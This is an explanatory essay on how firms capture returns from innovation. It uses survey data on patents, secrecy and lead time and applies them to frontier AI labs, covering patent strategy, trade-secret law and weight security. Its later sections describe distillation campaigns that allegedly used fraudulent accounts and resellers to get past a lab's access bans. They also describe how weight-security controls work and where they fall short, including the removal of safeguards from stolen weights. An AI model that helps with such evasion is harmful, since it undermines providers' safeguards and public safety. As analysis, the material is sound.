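# Lead time and secrecy over patents: what surveys of industrial firms found, and how AI labs protect their advantage

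## Appropriability and the two surveys that measured it

In the economics of innovation, appropriability is the degree to which an innovator, rather than its imitators, can capture the profits from its innovation. It matters because a company has to pay for research before earning anything from it. Suppose a company spends $50 million developing a better pump. A rival that buys one, takes it apart and builds its own pays only for the copying, so it can charge less. Competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of making a pump, leaving nothing to pay back the $50 million. A company that expects this may never start the research.

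Copying also makes an invention cheap and widespread, so buyers lose out if the law forbids it. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) describes patent law as an attempt to settle this conflict. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly, and in return the inventor has to publish how the invention works so that anyone can use it once the patent runs out. In practice, neither inventors nor the public get everything this bargain promises, because rivals find ways around many patents, and a brand that a company built under a patent can keep competitors out after the patent expires.

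Stronger protection is not always better for society either. When each advance builds on the last, strong rights over one can block the next. Levin and colleagues suggest that the rapid progress of semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s might have been impossible under strong patents. Dosi, Marengo and Pasquali (2006), in *How much should society fuel the greed of innovators?*, argue that the usual case for intellectual property, which treats it as a remedy for market failure, overlooks important features of technological knowledge and the role of institutions outside the market.

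A company has other ways to hold on to its profits. Secrecy means keeping rivals from learning how an innovation works. The law protects valuable secret information, called a trade secret, against theft and breach of confidence, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Lead time is an innovator's head start over its rivals, and the advantage this gives. The head start also gives the company more practice at making the product, which lowers its costs. Economists call this moving down the learning curve.

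Complementary assets are whatever a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it, such as factories, sales staff, customers or computing capacity. In 1986, the economist David Teece published a theory that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and on who owns the complementary assets, especially the specialised ones. If imitation is easy, the profit can go to a company with the right factories and sales network instead of the inventor. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel organise their review of the evidence, *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation*, around the same two factors and how they interact.

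All the survey results distinguish between product innovations, which are new or better things to sell, and process innovations, which are new or better ways of making them. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. The product it has to protect is its model weights, the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with a copy run the model. The process it has to protect is its training methods. It also has its lead over the other labs to protect.

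### The Yale survey of 1983

In the early 1980s, there was little evidence on which of these means companies relied on, and it came largely from studies of single industries. Levin and colleagues aimed to cover nearly all of American manufacturing with one questionnaire, run from Yale University in 1983. They drew firms from a *Business Week* list of publicly traded companies with substantial research spending. If a firm operated in several industries, they asked its head of research or chief executive to name people who knew each one. They received 650 completed questionnaires from an adjusted list of 1,562 business units, a response rate of 41.6%. The answers covered 130 lines of business, or narrowly defined industries such as semiconductors, cosmetics or roasted coffee.

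The managers answered as observers of their industry and not for their own company. This made them readier to take part, since they gave away nothing about their employer. They rated each means of protection from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"), with these average results:

| Means of protection (Yale, 1983) | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
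| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

The Yale survey found that managers rated secrecy above patents for processes but not for products, though people often summarise it as showing that firms prefer secrecy in general. For products, managers ranked secrecy last of the six methods, below even patents as a source of royalties. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a company wants customers to see and buy its new product, and anyone who buys it can study it, whereas a process can be kept inside the factory. For both products and processes, managers rated patents well below lead time, the learning curve and sales efforts.

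The pattern held across most industries. Sales and service efforts for products scored above 5 in four-fifths of them, while product patents scored that high in only a fifth. The main exception was the drug industry, where product patents scored 6.5. It was the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries in which most managers rated product patents above every alternative. Computer makers, the closest in the sample to today's AI companies, gave product patents 3.4 and process patents 3.3.

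Industries that scored patents high for preventing copying also tended to score them high for earning royalties, but neither score was strongly correlated with the other four. For processes, the scores for lead time, the learning curve and secrecy were correlated with one another. For products, the scores for lead time and the learning curve were correlated with the score for sales and service efforts. There seem to have been roughly two ways of protecting an innovation, patents and everything else, though this division accounts for only about 60% of the variation in the answers.

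### The Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994

Eleven years later, Richard Nelson and two new collaborators tried to improve on the Yale design. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), they drew a random sample of 3,240 industrial research laboratories in the United States and received 1,478 responses. They calculated a response rate of 54% after removing laboratories that turned out to do no research or no manufacturing. Their analysis leaves out the smallest businesses and uses 1,165 cases.

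The Carnegie Mellon survey's main change was to the question. It asked managers to consider their own innovations from the previous three years and give the percentage for which each means had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. Managers picked one of five bands, from "less than 10%" to "greater than 90%", and the averages below use the midpoint of each band. The survey also added manufacturing capability to the list of options and dropped the learning curve.

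| Means of protection (Carnegie Mellon, 1994) | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Complementary manufacturing | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Complementary sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Other legal means | 20.7% | 15.4% |

For products, lead time and secrecy tie for first place because the difference between them is not statistically significant. For processes, secrecy alone ranks first, though it protects no larger a share of processes than of products. It leads because the other mechanisms are less effective for processes than for products. This fits poorly with the Yale explanation, which implies that secrecy should work better for processes, which firms can hide inside the factory, than for products, which they sell.

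Each column adds up to 200% or more, so firms often protect one innovation in several ways. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a firm that relies on secrecy until a product goes on sale and then turns to a patent, aggressive marketing and its head start. When they looked at which answers went together, they found three broad strategies: lead time combined with manufacturing and sales capabilities, patents and other legal means, and secrecy. The grouping of lead time with capabilities fits Teece's theory, because a head start is worth little to a firm that cannot make and sell the product while it lasts.

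Individual industries differed widely from the average. Makers of communications equipment said that lead time protected 66% of their product innovations and patents 26%. In semiconductors, secrecy came first at 60%, followed by lead time at 53% and patents at 27%. Computer makers put lead time at 61%, secrecy at 44% and patents at 41%. Patents passed 50% only in drugs and medical equipment, and they did not come first in any industry.

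### What changed in between

Comparing the two tables directly would be misleading, because the scales differ and the Yale sample had larger firms. Cohen and colleagues therefore dropped firms with sales under $500 million from their own sample, matched 33 industries across the surveys, and compared ranks instead of scores. The next table shows in how many of those industries each means ranked first or second.

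| Ranked first or second, out of 33 industries | Products, 1983 | Products, 1994 | Processes, 1983 | Processes, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0 | 24 | 12 | 31 |
| Lead time | 28 | 18 | 31 | 10 |
| Sales and service | 32 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Patents | 7 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Manufacturing | not asked | 6 | not asked | 22 |

Patents gained some ground for products among these large firms, which is unsurprising because the United States had set up a special appeals court for patent cases in 1982 and patent holders had been winning more of their lawsuits since. Secrecy rose much more. Lead time and sales efforts fell back, but part of that fall must come from the new manufacturing option, which took many of the top places for processes. The new option cannot explain secrecy's rise, because adding an option can only lower the rankings of the others.

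Could the different wording have produced the rise? Cohen and colleagues think not, and give several reasons:

- Managers in 1994 were also more worried than those in 1983 about how much a patent discloses, which is what one would expect if secrecy had come to matter more.
- A pilot survey by the National Science Foundation in 1995 put questions to 236 firms on a subjective scale much like Yale's. It found secrecy just behind lead time for products and far ahead of patents.
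- The economist Josh Lerner found that trade secret disputes made up 43% of the intellectual property litigation in a sample of 530 firms.
- Japanese managers who answered the same questions as the Americans at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the major means, so the questions themselves do not seem to steer people towards it.

The 1995 pilot is the best of these because it nearly repeats the Yale question, though it covered a limited set of industries. Lerner's figure is weaker evidence because it shows that trade secrets mattered in the early 1990s but doesn't show that they had mattered less before.

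A difference that is harder to dismiss is that the Yale survey asked managers about their industry, while the Carnegie Mellon survey asked about their own firm. Managers presumably know far more about their own firm's secrets than about their rivals'. The Japanese result is some evidence against this worry too, because those managers also answered for their own firms. On balance, the rise looks real, but its size is uncertain.

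Cohen and colleagues write that they "do not know what is driving the apparent growth". They guess that competition in technology had grown since 1980, and that a firm wanting more protection can increase secrecy or patenting faster and more cheaply than it can build factories or lengthen its lead. An executive at a communications equipment company told them that one advantage of secrecy "is it is cheap".

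### How far to trust the answers

Both surveys report opinions. Zvi Griliches, an economist who commented on Levin and colleagues' Yale paper when it appeared, pointed out that managers might interpret a seven-point scale differently, so one manager's 5 might be another's 4 or 6. He reanalysed the data and found that answers about patents distinguished industries fairly well, but answers about secrecy, the learning curve and sales efforts barely did. In the discussion printed with the paper, Levin accepted that the answers could distinguish only about ten broad groups of industries, but maintained that these problems did not overturn the finding that patents rated poorly outside a few industries.

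The surveys' overall ordering of protection methods seems reliable, but fine comparisons, such as whether secrecy matters more in one branch of electronics than in another, do not. It would therefore be a mistake to pick the industry that most resembles AI and apply its scores to AI labs. The Carnegie Mellon survey's percentages are easier to interpret than Yale's scale, but managers still had to decide what counted as "effective".

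Managers within one industry also disagreed widely. When Levin and colleagues grouped industries with similar answers, the variation within the groups was almost twice the variation between them. Some of this may reflect real differences among firms in the same industry. One manager, asked about air and gas compressors, wanted to know whether they meant large, medium or small ones, since the technologies were fundamentally different. They told the manager to mark every answer that depended on size, but the manager returned the questionnaire with no answers marked.

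Griliches also had a more fundamental objection: patents are a legal instrument that a government can adjust, while lead time and secrecy are closer to descriptions of success. Being ahead is good, but a rating of lead time does not explain how a firm gets ahead or stays there. The Yale survey separately asked how long rivals need to duplicate an innovation (the imitation lag), and the answers had little connection with how highly managers rated lead time.

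The surveys included few young companies. The Yale survey excluded all firms without publicly traded securities, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results against patents, since a patent can be a small technology company's most marketable asset. Richard Gilbert, the other commentator on the paper, added that the sample could not include competitors that had already failed. The Carnegie Mellon sample included smaller firms, but its median firm still had 3,309 employees.

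Perhaps the most serious limit in applying the two surveys to AI is that both describe the typical innovation, while profits may depend on an unusual one. Cohen and colleagues note that a method that protects only 10% of a firm's innovations could be protecting 90% of their value. A frontier lab that earns most of its revenue from one or two models is an extreme case. An average over many small improvements is weak evidence of how such a lab protects those models.

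### Did the pattern last?

The best check on the old results is the US Census Bureau's survey of business research, which went to more than 40,000 firms a year in every size class and most industries. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, analysed the answers for 2008 to 2015. After weighting them to represent all American firms with five or more employees, they found that 14% of firms called trade secrets very or somewhat important and 5% said the same of patents. Most of these firms do no research, so the unweighted figures, in which research-performing firms count for more, are a better match for the earlier surveys. Those figures are 52% for trade secrets and 35% for patents.

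Mezzanotti and Simcoe's data also cover software and young firms, two gaps in the Yale and Carnegie Mellon surveys. Among information technology firms, a group that includes software publishers, 38% rated trade secrets important and 15% rated patents important. They found no consistent link between a firm's age and the importance it attached to any kind of intellectual property, but large firms rated every kind much more highly than small firms did. The ratings appear to reflect what firms do, since those that called patents important also obtained more of them.

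Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, an earlier and longer version of the study, conclude that many of the older patterns have persisted. The data can support that conclusion for the comparison of secrecy with patents but not for lead time, because the Census survey covered only legal forms of protection and had no question on lead time or complementary assets.

In later official surveys, companies also rated secrecy above patents. *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, reports that in 2018, 51.7% of companies that performed or funded research rated trade secrets very important, while 31.3% gave patents on inventions that rating. By 2022, the center found, these shares had fallen to about 45% and 28.1%, and the share of these companies that considered patents on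 inventions unimportant had risen from 50.5% to 55.5%. *Companies Prefer Trade Secrets To Patents To Protect Innovation, EUIPO Finds* (Standeford, 2017) reports that the European Union's intellectual property office found the same preference in Europe.

A separate American survey for 2018, which represents 4.8 million companies of all kinds, was the only one of these surveys to include nondisclosure agreements, contracts that forbid someone to pass on what they learn. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Importance of intellectual property protection, by type*, 10.2% of companies called these agreements very important, compared with 8.6% for trade secrets and 3.3% for patents on inventions. None of the surveys separates companies that train AI models from other technology businesses.

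## Patents: why firms rate them low, file them anyway, and what AI labs do

A patent lets its owner sue anyone who uses the invention without permission, but it gives no protection against a rival who gets the same result in a different way. Managers in both surveys complained about this more than anything else. In the Yale survey, managers rated the importance of eight possible limits on patents from 1 to 7. Levin and colleagues found that rivals' ability to "invent around" a patent legally averaged 5.49 for processes and 5.09 for products, while none of the other seven limits averaged more than 4.32. Managers gave middling scores to the difficulty of getting a patent, the risk that it would not survive a challenge, and the amount of information it reveals.

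The Carnegie Mellon survey asked managers about the most recent invention they had decided not to patent. Cohen and colleagues report that ease of inventing around the patent was again the reason managers cited most often. When managers had to pick the most important reason, the largest group chose the difficulty of showing that the invention was new, which any patent requires. Another 24% chose having to disclose information about the invention, and about as many chose inventing around.

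Publishing the details of an invention in a patent does little harm if nobody else may use them, but it can hurt the patent holder if they show a rival how to invent around the patent and reach the same result another way. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?" The Yale survey has some evidence that this happens. Managers estimated that patents usually raised both the cost and the time a rival would need to duplicate an innovation. However, for each kind of innovation, managers in between two and fourteen industries reported that a patent made copying cheaper or faster, and a disproportionate number of those industries were ones where managers also complained about disclosure.

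Chemicals are the main exception: like drug companies, makers of organic chemicals rated product patents highly in the Yale survey, giving them 6.1. Levin and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a molecule is easy to define. A company can show that its molecule is new, and a laboratory can check whether a rival's is identical. With a component of a complicated machine, the two sides have to argue over whether a different part does the same work in substantially the same way. The managers' cost estimates fit this explanation. They estimated that patents raised the cost of copying a new drug by an amount equal to about 40% of what the innovator had spent on research. For major new products in semiconductors, computers and communications equipment, the increase was only 7% to 15%.

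### Why firms patent anyway

The firms in the Carnegie Mellon survey applied for patents on 49% of their product innovations and 31% of their process innovations, in both cases more than the share they credited patents with protecting. Levin and colleagues had already wondered why firms bother. Executives had told them that patents help a company measure the performance of its research staff, and that some developing countries let in only firms that license technology to a local company. Cohen and colleagues put the question of motive to their managers directly, asking about the latest patent each had applied for:

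| Reason for applying (Carnegie Mellon, 1994) | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent copying | 96% | 78% |
| Block rivals from patenting related inventions | 82% | 64% |
| Prevent lawsuits | 59% | 47% |
| Enhance reputation | 48% | 34% |
| Strengthen the firm's hand in negotiations | 47% | 37% |
| Earn licensing revenue | 28% | 23% |
| Measure staff performance | 6% | 5% |

Measuring staff was a very minor reason for patenting. Nearly all firms still wanted to prevent copying, so their low ratings of patents don't mean they had given up on the ordinary purpose of a patent. But most patents also served other purposes, which depend on the kind of product.

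Cohen and colleagues call a product discrete if it contains few separately patentable elements, as a drug or a chemical does. A complex product, such as a computer or a telephone exchange, can contain hundreds. The maker of a discrete product can own all the patents it needs, and it blocks rivals by also patenting substitutes for its invention. Du Pont built such a "fence" in the 1940s by taking out more than 200 patents on substitutes for nylon. In complex industries, each firm usually owns patents on some of the parts that the others need. Any of them could sue, so they agree to let one another use their patents, which is called cross-licensing. A communications equipment executive said, "Mostly, your patents are used in horse trading."

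The survey answers for product patents show the contrast clearly:

| Motives named for the patent | Discrete products | Complex products |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, but not licensing revenue | 10.3% | 54.8% |
| Blocking and negotiation, but not licensing revenue | 10.1% | 44.7% |
| Blocking only, with neither negotiation nor licensing revenue (a "fence") | 45.0% | 10.6% |
| Licensing revenue | 37.5% | 28.8% |

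These percentages weight each manager's answer by the number of patents the firm applied for, so they mostly describe firms that patent heavily. If every manager counts equally, the gap in the second row shrinks to 26.2% against 18.5%. Large firms seem to do most of the patent trading. An electronics manager explained that if one company brings 15 good patents to a negotiation and the other brings 10, the second pays for the difference.

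Even a weak patent can be useful for this. Cohen and colleagues point out that it only has to give its owner the right to sue, because a lawsuit is expensive for the other side whoever wins. A firm that doubts it can get a patent can defend itself more cheaply by publishing the idea so that nobody else can patent it.

### What this predicts for AI

A frontier model is a complex product in this sense. It combines a network design, ways of preparing data, training methods and software for running the model on thousands of chips, and different companies can own patents on different parts. The surveys therefore suggest that frontier labs would file patents mainly to bargain and to deter lawsuits, and rely on other means to stay ahead. Three features of AI should weaken patents further, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

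A lab trains its models in data centres that outsiders cannot inspect, so a patent owner can rarely tell whether a rival is using its method. Cohen and colleagues give this as the reason patents protect fewer processes than products. One chemical company researcher told them that with a process, "if it's difficult to police, we'll take a second look before patenting." I expect this secrecy also makes patents less useful in bargaining, since a threat to sue is weaker when the owner has no evidence. The argument does not apply to features that users can see, or to open-weight models (which anyone may download) whose makers also describe how they trained them.

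**Methods can be varied.** If a rival has patented one training method, a lab can look for another that works about as well. American manufacturers' chief complaint about patents was that rivals could invent around them, and nothing about software makes that harder. Google has held a US patent since 2019 on the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. Its rivals built their models on that design without needing to invent around the patent, because Google had published the design in 2017 and did not stop them from using it. This is little evidence of how the patent would fare in court, but Google's position in language models clearly did not rest on excluding others from the transformer.

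**Models go out of date quickly.** The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and by then the lab has usually replaced the model. This reason for ignoring patents has the least support in the surveys. Managers in the Yale survey rated "technology moving so fast that patents are irrelevant" third-lowest of the eight limits, at 3.40 for processes and 3.34 for products. Computers and semiconductors were among the industries reporting the fastest flow of new products, yet semiconductor managers rated product patents 4.5, slightly above the average for all industries. AI may well move faster than anything in the 1983 sample. But a method can outlive many models, as the transformer has, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing. Speed also makes disclosure less harmful to the lab, because rivals read about the method only 18 months after the lab files.

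### What the labs have done

At least one frontier lab holds few patents. In its *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis*, Lumenci, which sells patent research, counts 61 Anthropic patents up to September 2025, apparently including published applications. Cohen and colleagues mention that Hewlett-Packard held some 50 patents just on how ink flowed through the head of its inkjet printer. Anthropic's low number fits the prediction, but the company was also only four years old, and patents take years to obtain.

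Anthropic seems to be planning to stay ahead by moving faster than its rivals, and patents would do little to help with that. The company filed a prospectus in October 2026, before offering shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. Companies tend to stress risks in a prospectus, so this may overstate the danger.

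OpenAI has publicly pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not cover anyone who brings claims against the company or its users, or who otherwise harms them, and the exception for other harm is broad enough to leave OpenAI considerable freedom. A defensive pledge also fits the motives that managers in complex industries reported in 1994, since a company can promise never to sue first and still keep patents to deter others from suing.

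That deterrent works only against a company that sells products of its own. Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations has sued OpenAI for infringing five AI patents. If the plaintiff sells nothing, OpenAI has nothing to countersue over, however many patents it owns. Retrieval, personalization and content generation are also things users can see a chatbot do, and one would expect lawsuits over such visible features if training methods are hard to police.

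### What US law allows

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and courts have often treated mathematics and software as abstract ideas. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the federal appeals court for patent cases considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and assign programmes to television stations. It ruled that inventors cannot patent the application of ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself.

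*Ex parte Desjardins*, decided at the US patent office later that year, shows how an AI training method can avoid rejection as an abstract idea. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training a model on new tasks while preserving what it had learned from earlier ones. A panel of the office's appeal board had rejected the application on that ground, but a review panel that included the office's director overturned the rejection, reasoning that the invention improved how the model itself works. DeepMind still did not get its patent, because a separate rejection for obviousness remained in place. The office has since made the decision binding on its own examiners and judges, though the courts do not have to follow it.

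Under the two decisions, an improvement to training is more likely to get a patent than a new use of ordinary machine learning, which may not qualify at all. But infringement of a training patent is hard to detect, whereas a new use is often easy to spot in a rival's product.

### Evidence on the other side

Companies are nonetheless patenting AI in large numbers. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports the annual count by the data company IFI CLAIMS, which also found that applications for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were growing faster. The count shows that the industry does not ignore patents, but it is weaker evidence that patents protect AI well. Firms in the Carnegie Mellon survey also patented about half of their new products, even though they rated patents below every other major means of protection. The worldwide count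 also covers far more companies than the few that train frontier models.

A more serious objection is that both surveys largely missed start-ups. In the Carnegie Mellon data, smaller firms were more likely to say they patented to improve their reputation, which Cohen and colleagues link to the need to attract investors or partners. But they were also more likely to cite the cost of defending a patent in court as a reason not to apply.

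Frontier labs do not seem to need patents to attract money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, though its patent portfolio was still small a year earlier. A start-up that applies other companies' models to one line of business has more reason to want a patent, but its invention is also the kind most likely to be found ineligible for one under the *Recentive* ruling.

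## Secrecy: what it can protect in an AI model, and how it fails

A lab that cannot stop rivals from using its methods can still try to keep those methods secret. Levin and his co-authors thought secrecy suited processes better than products because customers can take apart what they buy. By the same reasoning, secrecy suits training methods, because users of the finished model see neither the data nor the steps that produced it.

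A model that a lab runs on its own computers and sells access to over the internet is harder to classify, because it is a product that the customer never receives. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay in the data centre. This hides how the model works, but each answer still shows some of what the model can do, and a rival can buy millions of answers.

Releasing a model's weights gives the whole product to both customers and competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding start-up Cursor used one of the Kimi models, made by the Chinese lab Moonshot, to help build its own coding agent. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used another Kimi model to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But the weights do not show what data or training methods produced them, so a company can release its model and still keep much of its process secret.

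### What trade secret law forbids and allows

Unlike a patent, a trade secret gives its owner a claim only against people who obtained or used it wrongfully. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy among the wrongful means. It expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it is made). If a second lab invents the same training method on its own, the first has no claim against it, and if the second lab then publishes the method, neither lab can protect it as a trade secret any longer.

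Companies try to forbid more than this by contract. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, notes that Anthropic's terms of service bar customers from reverse engineering its services or using them to train competing models. Variant regards copying between labs as a useful check on the largest ones, so it isn't a neutral source, but its analysis presents arguments on both sides.

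A court could refuse to enforce a ban on reverse engineering because the ban takes away a right that trade secret law preserves, but most courts have not done so. A customer could also argue that a ban on training with a model's answers is really a ban on copying, which federal copyright law governs in the United States. That law can override a contract claim that protects the same rights. Neither argument is much help to someone who gained access with a false identity, since the right to reverse engineer belongs only to people who obtained the product fairly.

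### How rivals learn

The Yale survey also asked managers how effective various ways of learning about a rival's innovations were, on the same scale from 1 to 7. Levin and colleagues report these averages, to which the last column adds the nearest equivalent in AI:

| Way of learning (Yale, 1983) | Products | Processes | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 5.00 | 4.76 | Parallel discovery |
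| Reverse engineering | 4.83 | 4.07 | Distillation |
| Licensing | 4.62 | 4.58 | Paid access to a model |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.08 | 4.02 | Staff moves between labs |
| Publications and meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 | Papers and technical reports |
| Patent disclosures | 4.01 | 3.88 | Patent disclosures |
| Conversations with the rival's staff | 3.64 | 3.64 | Conversations between researchers |

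Reverse engineering is the only method that managers rated much higher for products than for processes, which supports the Yale explanation. Independent research, which got the top rating, is a bigger problem for companies that rely on secrecy, because secrecy cannot prevent it. One manager told the Yale team that working out what a competitor had done could also help a company's own research in other areas.

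OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, shows how briefly secrecy may protect a lead. OpenAI released it in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to work through problems at length, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, along with a paper describing its training method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from them. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Either way, o1's release had already shown rivals that the approach worked, which a lab can hardly hide while selling the model.

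Labs can't easily stop competitors from hiring their researchers in California, where most American labs are based, because state law voids nearly all noncompete agreements. Researchers may take their general skills to a new employer but not documents or specific secrets. This rule is hard to enforce when the secret is an idea that someone can remember. xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get its secrets. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described misconduct by departing employees but not by OpenAI.

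Publication is the easiest channel for labs to close, and several have been publishing less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of data used to train it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. AI companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed some of the questions.

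DeepSeek and some other Chinese labs still publish a good deal about their methods. This limits what American labs gain from secrecy, because a published method that works about as well as a secret one is nearly as useful to a rival.

Licensing ranked third for products in the Yale survey, but frontier labs seldom license their training methods to one another. Instead, they sell access to their models on terms that forbid using it to train competing models. A rival that ignores those terms can learn a great deal from this access.

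### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a rival's model resembles reverse engineering, except that it doesn't reveal how the rival produced the abilities being copied, because the outputs mostly show what good answers look like.

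Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

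In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, bringing in Alibaba and other firms for a total of seven labs since February. The largest figures in the two reports are:

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
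| MiniMax | over 13 million | no comparable figure |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |

The two columns suggest that banning accounts had not stopped the practice. They can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Anthropic did not state the period for the February figures and may have become better at detection.

The September account also supports the Yale explanation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use and rivals therefore cannot study. But withholding its best model is expensive for a lab because it gives up sales. Variant expects American labs to accept some of that cost by limiting public access to their newest models and selling more through negotiated contracts with businesses.

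#### What the accused firms say

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reports that none of the three labs had issued a statement by the day after the February accusation. The replies came in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), a Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, leaving two weeks to train a frontier model. Other AI experts objected that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

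China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and describes it as the Chinese government's first direct response.

The dates are a good answer to the claim about Fable but not to the wider charge. Anthropic later said Moonshot had collected answers mainly from Opus models, which had been on sale longer. A lab could also use distilled data late in training, so it would not have to train from scratch when a new model came out.

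EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor a September advisory from American agencies measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges indicates how hard a lab tried to copy a model but doesn't measure how much ability the lab gained. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these labs collected, so the labs plausibly benefited. However, Anthropic also cites the distillation campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China, which would protect its lead.

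#### Whether it is illegal

Calling distillation "theft" overstates the legal protection Anthropic has. Variant argues that a copyright claim would probably fail, because the US Copyright Office does not treat purely AI-generated text as copyrightable and Anthropic's terms assign any rights in the answers to the user. A trade secret claim would also be difficult. The weights and training methods are secret, but the distiller sees only the model's answers, and no court has held that a large collection of answers amounts to those secrets.

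Anthropic's case is much stronger when the rival used fake accounts or came back after a ban, because Anthropic can then sue over the deception rather than the training. At least one appeals court has held that using bots to gather more data than a person feasibly could may be an improper way to acquire a trade secret. But Variant calls the claims against Chinese labs "a right without a remedy", because an American judgment is hard to enforce in China.

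A contract also binds only those who agree to it, so a lab that buys transcripts from a reseller may have broken no promise to Anthropic. An American company that trains on answers from an open-weight Chinese model is even further removed from any contract with Anthropic. If that model learned from Claude, Anthropic's domestic competitors may gain some of Claude's abilities in a way that Anthropic can hardly challenge.

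### Stolen ideas and stolen weights

Taking files from inside a company is the clearest violation of trade secret law. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The defence argued that Google had let too many employees see the documents for them to count as secrets. The jury evidently thought Google had taken reasonable steps to protect them.

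Ding's documents described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. They could have saved a competitor years of design work, but the competitor would still have needed to build the machines, write much of the software and train a model. Similarly, a company that learns a training method from a researcher it has hired needs computing power and skilled staff to use it, and few companies have these complementary assets.

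A stolen file of weights is a finished model. The thief needs enough chips to run it but doesn't have to train it, and can modify it to remove its safeguards. But the thief does not get the means to build the next version, so the stolen model's commercial value falls as the original lab releases better models. The danger from misuse does not fall in the same way, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after it is outdated.

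Weights are easier to guard than ideas because they fill a file of several terabytes, which takes time to move. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. The company aims to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, including criminals and corporate spies. It says its protections do not yet extend to the most capable state attackers or to insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Ding was also an insider, but he had access to a different kind of secret.

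### The cost to oversight

To judge whether a lab's models are safe, outsiders need some of the facts that the lab hides from rivals. The training data affects what dangerous knowledge a model has, and the training method affects whether its stated reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour. A lab may also use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. A buyer can test a pump even if the maker keeps its process secret, but tests of a finished AI model reveal much less about how it will behave in new situations.

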